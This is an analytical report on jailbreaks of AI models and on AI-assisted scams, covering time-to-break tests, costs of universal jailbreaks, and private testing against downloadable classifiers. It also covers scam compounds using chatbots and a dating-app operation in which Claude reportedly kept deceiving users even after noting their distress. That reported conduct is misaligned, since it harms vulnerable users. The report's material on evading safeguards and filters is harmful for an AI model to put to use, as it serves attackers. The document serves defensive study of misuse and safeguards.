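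Within a few hours, AISI had a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to answer single questions about hacking. In about two more days, AISI extended it to longer tasks. The model then sometimes carried out several harmful steps, but AISI could not reliably get it to complete a whole task. These were interim results from a short test, and AISI warned that the times are not comparable with those for other models. Anthropic expected the safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts.

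### What the extra hours buy

A longer search gives the defender more chances to notice it. The bounty hunters who attacked Cunningham and colleagues' final system made about 114 attempts an hour. Suppose an attacker works at that pace and each attempt has a 0.1% chance of alerting the developer. Suppose also that the developer fixes each jailbreak a day after the attacker starts using it, and that the attacker then needs just as long to find the next one. As with malware, the attacker has a working jailbreak for T / (T + R) of the time, where T is the one day the jailbreak works before the fix and R is the time spent searching.

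| Time to find a jailbreak | Attempts | Chance that all go unnoticed | Share of time with a working jailbreak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 minutes | 19 | 98% | 99% |
| 7 hours | about 800 | 45% | 77% |
| 30 hours | about 3,400 | 3% | 44% |

The alert rate and the one-day fix are illustrative, and a careful attacker would make fewer attempts than a bounty hunter who has no reason to hide. Even so, a system that takes 30 hours to break is clearly better than one that takes 10 minutes, although somebody broke every system in the table. The speed of the fix also matters a lot. If the developer took a week to respond, an attacker who needed 30 hours would have a working jailbreak 85% of the time.

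Time to break has its own weaknesses as a measure. It depends on who is attacking, and AISI expects novices to need far longer than its experts. Researchers can also automate part of the search, so expert hours don't count all the work. The biggest weakness is that the time applies only to the first person to find the jailbreak. If an expert's time costs $100 an hour, a seven-hour search costs $700, but a seller with 100 customers needs only $7 from each to cover it. Once the jailbreak is public, as in AISI's 10-minute case, the next attacker hardly has to search. Developers therefore also need to measure how long a jailbreak keeps working after people start to share it.

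Some researchers measure the effort needed to break a model in money instead of time. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the nonprofit research group FAR.AI, estimated how much an attacker using the group's tools would spend to find a universal jailbreak in four models. It defined a universal jailbreak as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain.

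| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
| --- | --- |
| Grok 4.5 | $58 across all domains tested, $24 for cybersecurity |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | More than $14,000 (none found) |
| Claude Fable 5 | More than $14,000 (none found) |

FAR.AI stresses that these figures measure how hard a jailbreak is to find and aren't market prices. They apply only to the attacks FAR.AI tried, and a skilled attacker could do better. The ranking is still useful because criminals can choose which model to attack. It may help explain why Kriminal sent most of its chats to an earlier version of Grok, though price and convenience could explain that too.

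### Disputes over what counts as broken

Soon after Fable 5's launch, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it. Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Such a dispute is hard to settle when a model can only be called "broken" or "unbroken", because an attacker may get the model to say something it shouldn't without getting anything dangerous.

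In a more serious incident, Anthropic took Fable 5 off the market for 19 days because of a jailbreak and brought it back on 1 July 2026, according to ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Launches Cyber Jailbreak Severity Framework for Fable 5 Safeguards*. Anthropic confirmed the return and published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks, with five levels from informational to critical.

Quartz (2026) lists four factors that determine the rating: how much capability the attacker gains, how many kinds of task the gain covers, how easily someone could turn it into a weapon, and how easy the jailbreak is to discover. Time to break is mainly relevant to the last factor, so a jailbreak that takes weeks to find could still be critical if it unlocks everything, and one that takes five minutes may be trivial if it only gives answers found in any textbook.

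### Classifiers that anyone can download

Anthropic keeps its classifiers on its own servers, but some other classifiers are open-weight. An attacker can download one, run it on a private machine and try as many disguises as they like without the developer finding out. This is the closest AI equivalent of running an antivirus engine with its reporting switched off.

How much the attacker learns depends on where the classifier is used. If it protects an open-weight model on the attacker's own computer, the attacker doesn't need to fool it. AISI points out that users of open-weight models can disable such monitors and cheaply remove the trained refusals, and that the developer can't repair a copy it no longer hosts. Private testing matters more when a company uses an open-weight classifier to protect a model on its own servers, because the attacker can test jailbreaks on their own copy of the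 classifier and send the company only the finished one.

OpenAI's system may be partly exposed to this. The slower model that checks Astra's answers is "similar to gpt-oss-safeguard", a classifier that OpenAI has released for anyone to download, so an attacker could practice on the public model. But OpenAI trained its own version specially, and the attacker would also need to get past the fast classifier, Astra's refusals and the account monitoring. The classifiers that read Astra's internal activity are especially hard to imitate, because OpenAI tunes them to each model and outsiders have no copy of Astra. Anthropic's probe has the same advantage. An attack that passes offline tests would still be untested against the layers that are hardest to pass, like malware tested on an antivirus product cut off from the vendor's cloud.

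A small company that uses a standard downloaded classifier unchanged has much less protection from attackers who test privately. It may still be better off than with no classifier, since many attackers won't go to this trouble. Changing the rules, retraining the classifier on its own examples and watching for suspicious accounts would make practice on the public version less informative.

### No misuse found on Fable

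Anthropic reported no misuse of Fable or Mythos models in September 2026 apart from the one distillation case. This could mean that the new classifiers worked or that misuse went unnoticed.

How much the statement rules out depends on the share of misuse that Anthropic detects, which nobody outside the company knows. If Anthropic has a probability d of detecting each operation, independent of the others, the chance that it finds none of N operations is (1 − d)ᴺ. At a detection rate of 50%, it would miss all five of five operations only about 3% of the time, so finding none is good evidence that there were fewer than five. At 10%, the chance of missing every operation falls to about 3% only when there are 33 of them.

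Anthropic may also tend to miss the operations that use the best jailbreaks, because a jailbreak that hides a request from the classifiers could hide it from the company's other monitoring too. In that case, a clean record would be weak evidence about the best attackers. The distillation case at least shows that Anthropic can detect some misuse of these models.

The report's evidence is also limited by time, since the 19-day suspension left attackers only about two months to use Fable 5 before the reporting period ended. The report also presents cases selected because they were notable or new. Its claim about cyber operations is stronger, since Anthropic says it found no malicious activity on Fable or Mythos at all. A jailbreak demonstrated without harming anyone would not contradict this claim.

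Independent tests would make the statement more informative. AISI or a testing company could estimate d by running harmless imitations of criminal operations on Fable without warning Anthropic's investigators, then counting how many the investigators found.

### Sharing jailbreaks between companies

One company's discovery could help others, as happened when VirusTotal sent antivirus vendors the files their products had missed. In 2025, member companies of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. The draft severity scale that Anthropic is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners could make such reports easier to compare. Anthropic also planned to collect possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 through HackerOne.

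In September 2025, AISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre examined how far coordinated disclosure, the usual practice for software flaws, could apply to AI safeguards. Under coordinated disclosure, the person who finds a flaw tells the company privately and gives it time to fix the problem before making the flaw public.

Jailbreaks are harder to share than malware, mainly because they are not self-contained. Any vendor can copy a malicious file exactly and run it on an isolated computer to see what it does. A jailbreak may work on one model and fail on the next version. It may also depend on the system's settings, a long conversation or separate software that feeds the model its tasks. OpenAI asks its outside testers for the full record of an attack so it can reproduce it. Another company with that record might still have to adapt the attack to find out whether its own model has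 the same weakness.

Even the simplest form of sharing works poorly for prompts. Antivirus vendors can exchange hashes, which identify a file without revealing its contents. A hash of a prompt stops matching as soon as someone changes a word, which anybody can do, whereas malware authors need a crypter or some programming skill to alter a file without breaking it.

The contents of a report can also be dangerous or private. A report that proves a biological jailbreak works may contain the answer the guardrail was supposed to withhold. Records of real attacks can include a customer's documents, especially if the attacker used a stolen account. Anyone with access to the model could use a leaked prompt immediately, so each company that receives a report adds to the risk. For the most dangerous subjects, companies could instead share a general description of the weakness and harmless test questions.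 The recipient would have to work harder to find the problem in its own model, but a leak would help an attacker much less.

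## Scams: refusals, filters and victims

Anthropic's strongest classifiers look for requests about subjects such as weapons and hacking, which can seem dangerous on their own. Many of a scammer's requests do not seem dangerous, because a scam message may read like any friendly greeting, job offer or charity appeal, and only the sender's intention makes it fraudulent.

An AI-assisted scam has to get past the model, which may refuse to write the message, then any filter that protects the recipient, and finally the recipient, who may not believe the message. Of the three, the filter is most like antivirus software, because a scammer can switch models but can't choose which phone or email service the recipient uses.

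These hurdles also differ in how often they apply. Someone who sends the same email to 100,000 people needs a model to write it only once, while the filter checks every copy and each person who receives one decides separately whether to click. If a scammer sends N messages, the filter stops a share f, and a share c of the delivered messages get a click, the scam gets N × (1 − f) × c clicks. The filter rates and the 6% click rate in this table are illustrative.

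| Message | Stopped by the filter | Delivered, of 100,000 | Click rate | Clicks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 98% | 2,000 | 4.5% | 90 |
| More persuasive | 98% | 2,000 | 6% | 120 |
| Harder to filter | 96% | 4,000 | 4.5% | 180 |

A drop of two percentage points in the filter's success doubles the number of clicks, so a scammer has a strong reason to test messages against it. Refusals aren't in the formula because they affect only how long it takes to get a usable message. But in scams that depend on long conversations, if a model writes every reply, it can refuse each time, and its developer collects more evidence.

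### What scam centres use AI for

A romance-baiting scammer builds a friendship or romance with the victim over weeks, then persuades them to put money into a fake cryptocurrency investment. Criminal syndicates run many of these scams from compounds in Southeast Asia, where trafficked people do much of the typing. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders, mostly low-level workers who had survived trafficking.

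From late 2024 the team also asked insiders about AI, and all 34 interviewed from then on reported using ChatGPT every day. Workers used it to translate messages, improve drafts and suggest replies to victims. Their bosses told them to avoid Chinese models for fear of government surveillance. The researchers found the insiders through charities, survivor networks and field contacts, so they may not represent every compound. But three former forced labourers described similar uses in Reuters' *We set out to craft a phishing scam*.

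AI had not replaced the workers. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff worked on finding victims and winning their trust, which is largely done through scripted text. Insiders said trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for API access to a model. Senior staff took over to get the money, a stage the syndicates considered too important to automate.

OpenAI's investigations also describe scammers using AI for routine work. *Operation "Wrong Number"* (2025) covers accounts, probably in Cambodia, that wrote messages in six languages offering high pay for trivial online tasks. *Scam operations* (2025) describes networks, probably in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria, that used ChatGPT for scripts, impersonation and translation. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a later network from Cambodia that posed as a dating agency for young Indonesian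 men and used both an automated chatbot and people typing requests into ChatGPT. OpenAI's lead investigator told a briefing that the general trend in misuse was "evolution, not revolution" (KERO 23ABC, *Evolution, not revolution*).

OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a scam network that was probably in or near the Cambodian town of Poipet. OpenAI found it through a lead from WhatsApp, where the scammers talked to some of their targets. The network used ChatGPT to invent people, translate conversations and produce images of forged passports and legal notices. It also used ChatGPT for office work, including records of workers' debts and fines. Those records could have been more incriminating than the messages to victims, because they included notes on escape attempts. The scammers' communications suggest that they contacted hundreds of people. OpenAI banned the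 accounts but could not confirm how much money the victims lost.

### The dating apps

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a much more automated business, which it calls GTG-15001. A Chinese app studio used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to write messages for most of the profiles on them, while advertising the service as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 invented people talking to at least 25,000 users. Claude handled about 2.36 million messages, an average of at most about 94 per user. Users paid to refill a limited allowance of messages and matches, so the studio made money from the conversations.

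About a quarter of the profiles belonged to real people, whom the studio paid to make video calls and follow users on social media. Another company's model suggested replies for them, and a third model made profile pictures, so each AI company had only part of the evidence.

Claude stayed in character in effectively all the exchanges Anthropic sampled. The studio's instructions resembled those for an ordinary role-play or companion app, and no single exchange revealed the deception or the payments. In a few cases, including when a user disclosed serious illness or distress, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but still answered in character.

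Anthropic doesn't explain what first alerted it to the studio. It says that most of the accounts came through Chinese proxy networks, which resell access to AI models, and that its general checks for account abuse often catch such accounts. A provider can therefore stop a scam without recognising any of its messages as fraudulent. Anthropic banned the accounts and shared its findings with the other AI companies.

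Another group in the report lured customers by selling cheap access to Claude. It secretly sent their requests to a different model and stole their Anthropic logins to sell to other resellers. The fraud didn't require Claude to comply with any request.

### Does a scammer need a jailbreak?

In 2025, Reuters reporters asked six popular chatbots to write phishing emails aimed at older Americans. Phishing emails trick people into giving up money or private information. The chatbots mostly refused when the request made the fraud clear, but all of them wrote deceptive emails after mild persuasion or a simple cover story. A request that failed in one chat could also succeed in a new one minutes later. If a model refuses nine out of ten identical requests, and each attempt is independent, ten attempts have a 65% chance of producing at least one answer.

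The reporters worked with Fred Heiding, a Harvard researcher. *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) reports a more systematic test. Six models each received 40 requests, ten in each of four styles, and another AI model judged the 240 answers. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 were the least likely to help. The other four each complied with at least 70% of the requests in one or more styles. Developers have since released newer models, and Google said it retrained Gemini after Reuters contacted the company, so these rates don't describe the current market.

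The tests probably overstate how much refusals hinder scams, because many of their requests made the deception obvious. A worker in a scam compound can ask for a translation without mentioning fraud. A model that refused to translate affectionate messages would fail many honest couples, and scammers could use ordinary translation software instead.

Jailbreaks are more useful when the text itself is incriminating, such as a fake tax demand or bank alert. Four of the six chatbots wrote messages like these for Reuters, but only after the reporter gave a reason. A scammer with a criminal chatbot subscription might not have to give one. But ordinary access to a good model seems to be enough for most of the conversation in a romance scam.

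Filters that developers add to a chatbot have the same difficulty. Gressel and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write four kinds of dialogue, 250 of each, and ran them through three moderation tools. They counted a dialogue as flagged if a tool marked any message in it.

| Dialogue | Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | Moderation API (OpenAI) | Perspective (Google) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tax scam | 97.6% | 0% | 0% |
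| Online-shopping scam | 75.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Romance-baiting | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary chat | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |

Every flag on the romance-baiting dialogues was for the wrong reason, such as mistaking teasing for harassment, so the researchers put the true detection rate at zero. OpenAI's and Google's tools look mainly for abusive language, which explains why they missed the other scams too. Llama Guard did well when the scammer made threats or asked for money, but the romance dialogues stopped before that stage. A scammer who has not yet asked for anything may be indistinguishable from a friend. Gressel and colleagues recommend judging how a whole conversation develops, for example when quick intimacy leads to talk of investments.

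### Filters on phones and in email

Filters on the recipient's side can use evidence that the AI company lacks, such as who sent the message. *How Android provides the most effective protection to keep you safe* (Farafonova, Pastor Nieto and Pareek, 2025) explains that Google's messaging app moves known spam to a separate folder based on the sender's reputation and the message's content. A second system, Scam Detection, uses AI on the phone to look for signs of a conversational scam in messages from unknown senders, and warns the user if it finds any. Google says Android blocks or warns about more than 10 billion suspected malicious calls and messages a month.

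Google's *Staying One Step Ahead* reports that Scam Detection for messages has reached more than 20 countries. A newer version on some expensive phones uses a Gemini model to detect romance-baiting scams, which Google says lack the typical warning signs. A separate version listens to phone calls, but it is off by default, so it protects only people who know to turn it on.

Google's evidence doesn't show what share of scams these systems catch. In a survey it ran with the polling company YouGov, Android users were 58% more likely than iPhone users to report receiving no scam texts in the previous week. The result depends on people's memories, and scammers may not target both groups equally. Google also cites two comparisons by outside companies, one of which it describes as funded. Both compared the protections that phones offer, and a phone with all of them could still miss many scams.

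Independent tests have found weaknesses in scam filters. *Short Message Service (SMS) Phishing Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a research review, describes a comparison of filtering apps in which Robokiller caught the most phishing texts but also blocked a high percentage of harmless ones. NomoRobo stopped a large share with few false alarms. *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026) tested VirusTotal and several language models on scam texts posted on Reddit. The tools were systematically worse at detecting scams that asked for a reply.

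A message that asks for a reply may contain no web address, so a reputation check has less to look up. Scan4You's customers checked their web addresses before a campaign, but many text scammers have no address to check. *An Overview of 7726 User Reports* (2025) studied messages forwarded to 7726, a number for reporting suspicious texts, and found that most of the scams had no link. The paper's classifier, like an antivirus engine, did worse on what it had not seen before, scoring 80% on new types of scam and 89% on known ones.

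It is also hard to measure how many legitimate messages an AI filter would block. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) tested two leading models as detectors on 381 emails, but only 18 were legitimate. Even a model that correctly passed all 18 could still block as many as 15% of legitimate emails in wider use, too many for an ordinary inbox.

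Some companies now let AI agents handle email, so software may make decisions that a person would otherwise have made. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) reports that some of these agents missed more than 97% of phishing emails when given instructions deliberately designed to weaken their defences. That is a worst case, but it shows that even a good model can filter email poorly if its owner sets it up badly.

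### From the words to the sender

Spam filters had a similar problem long before chatbots. Early filters relied heavily on words and phrases common in spam, so spammers changed the spelling or put the text in a picture. Email providers gave more weight to the sender, including whether an address had sent spam before and how many recipients had complained. They also adopted authentication standards, which let the owner of a domain list the servers that may send its email and attach a cryptographic signature. A provider can then tell whether a message came from the domain it names and check that domain's record. Filters still examine the content, but a spammer can no longer succeed just by rewriting it.

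AI strengthens the case for checking the sender. A model can write thousands of versions of the same email at almost no cost, so a filter that recognises old wording soon becomes outdated. Scammers can also use the models that detect scams to revise a message until it passes. Heiding and Lermen argue that content alone generally isn't enough to determine intent, since a fraudulent message and an honest one can be identical. They favour cryptographic proof of who sent a message and identity checks on people who buy domains.

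A new sender costs more than a new message. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that the identity documents for a social media profile often cost $70 to $100, around 20 times the price of Trim's $4 API key. Blocking the profile could therefore hurt a scammer more than banning the AI account. But scammers still replace senders in large numbers. In one month, Google blocked more than 100 million suspicious phone numbers from RCS, the successor to SMS texting.

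Scammers can also exploit someone else's good reputation. Kratos, a service that sold phishing kits for stealing Microsoft logins, reached victims through trusted platforms, which made it harder to detect, according to CERT-EU's *Cyber Brief (July 2026)* (2026). American and German police dismantled it that month. Another group in Anthropic's report automated the creation of accounts on financial exchanges and marketplaces, got them through identity checks and kept them for later use. Antivirus vendors faced the same problem when criminals obtained code-signing certificates that made malware look trustworthy.

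A scammer may be able to test a phone's filter without the filter's developer finding out. According to Google's *Use Scam Detection*, the phone analyses calls itself and sends no audio or transcript to Google. This protects customers' privacy, but it also means Google would learn no more about a scammer testing on their own phone than about any other customer. There is no public evidence that scammers do this on a large scale, and they would learn little from it about the sender checks that run elsewhere.

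### Twelve clicks

Reuters and Heiding also tested the emails on people. The reporters generated several dozen and chose the nine that seemed most likely to work, which came from five of the chatbots. Heiding sent one to three emails to each of 108 older Californians who had volunteered for a study about emails. Twelve people, or 11%, clicked a link. With so few volunteers, sampling error alone means the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 18%.

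The 11% is a share of people, most of whom presumably received more than one email. Of the 268 emails, 4.5% got a click. That figure is more comparable to the 5.8% that the security company Proofpoint found for millions of simulated phishing emails its clients sent to their own employees. By this measure, the chatbots' emails did slightly worse than ordinary training exercises, although the audiences were different and the volunteers may have been more careful than usual.

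The test had no comparison group that received human-written emails, so it can't show whether AI made the deception more effective. The results also don't establish a ranking of the chatbots. None of ChatGPT's 33 emails got a click, but that would happen about 22% of the time even if each had the average 4.5% chance. The study didn't report how many emails reached an inbox, so spam filters could have blocked emails to some of the people who appeared to resist. Clicks also don't measure financial losses, which banks can sometimes prevent. One volunteer who clicked had earlier given his card details to a real scammer, but his bank blocked the $200 charge.

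Nobody appears to have repeated the Reuters test with newer models. The closest recent study, *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), asked people to rate emails that AI had personalised using public social media posts. They found these emails less suspicious than another group found a set of existing phishing emails. But the group that saw the AI emails knew slightly less about phishing, scoring 0.51 against the other group's 0.58, which could explain part of the difference. People rating emails may also be more alert than people clearing an inbox.

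Gressel and colleagues tested a longer relationship. For a week, 22 people exchanged messages with a human and an AI agent, without knowing that one of them was an AI. On the last day, each partner asked them to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of them and the human 18%, a difference of about six people. Participants also trusted the AI more.

The comparison is not entirely fair. The human partners had six hours of training and chatted as part of their normal jobs, while real scammers have months of practice and face punishment if they fail. The human and AI partners also recommended different apps, and a productivity app may have appealed to more people than a puzzle game. Still, the study shows that a 2025 model could keep a stranger's trust for a week. Because participants had agreed to chat for at least 15 minutes a day, the study doesn't show how many strangers would have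 answered the first message.

### What victims reveal to the scammer

When a model writes a scam email, the scammer learns only that the model didn't refuse. Clicks, replies and payments show whether the email worked, but the developer sees none of them if the model only wrote it. Heiding and Lermen warn that criminals can try different models and emails on small groups before sending the best version widely. Antivirus vendors similarly couldn't see the scan results that Scan4You customers compared in private.

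A lack of reply is harder to interpret than a scan result, because it could mean that a filter stopped the message or that the recipient ignored it, and the scammer would need to fix a different problem in each case. A conversation gives more detailed feedback. For example, the dating-app studio's software tracked which users had begun to suspect they were talking to a bot.

In that case the users' messages also passed through Claude, and workers in the compounds paste victims' replies into ChatGPT. So the AI company gets some of the same feedback as the scammer, though it may not recognise it. But it doesn't see the payment, which usually happens elsewhere. Banks and messaging services hold that evidence, so leads like the one from WhatsApp may help AI companies more than stricter refusals would.

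Scammers also can't test a message on real people in private, because any recipient can report it, and testing on more people makes a report more likely. A phone company can then block the sender, but the scammer can reuse the idea with new wording from another number.

Some people who receive a suspicious message ask a chatbot whether it is a scam. This gives the chatbot's developer a copy of the message, much as VirusTotal's users gave antivirus companies copies of new malware. OpenAI says ChatGPT flags more scams than it helps scammers carry out, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*. The comparison probably undercounts the scams ChatGPT helps with, because scammers who ask for a translation don't reveal its purpose as openly as people checking for a scam do.
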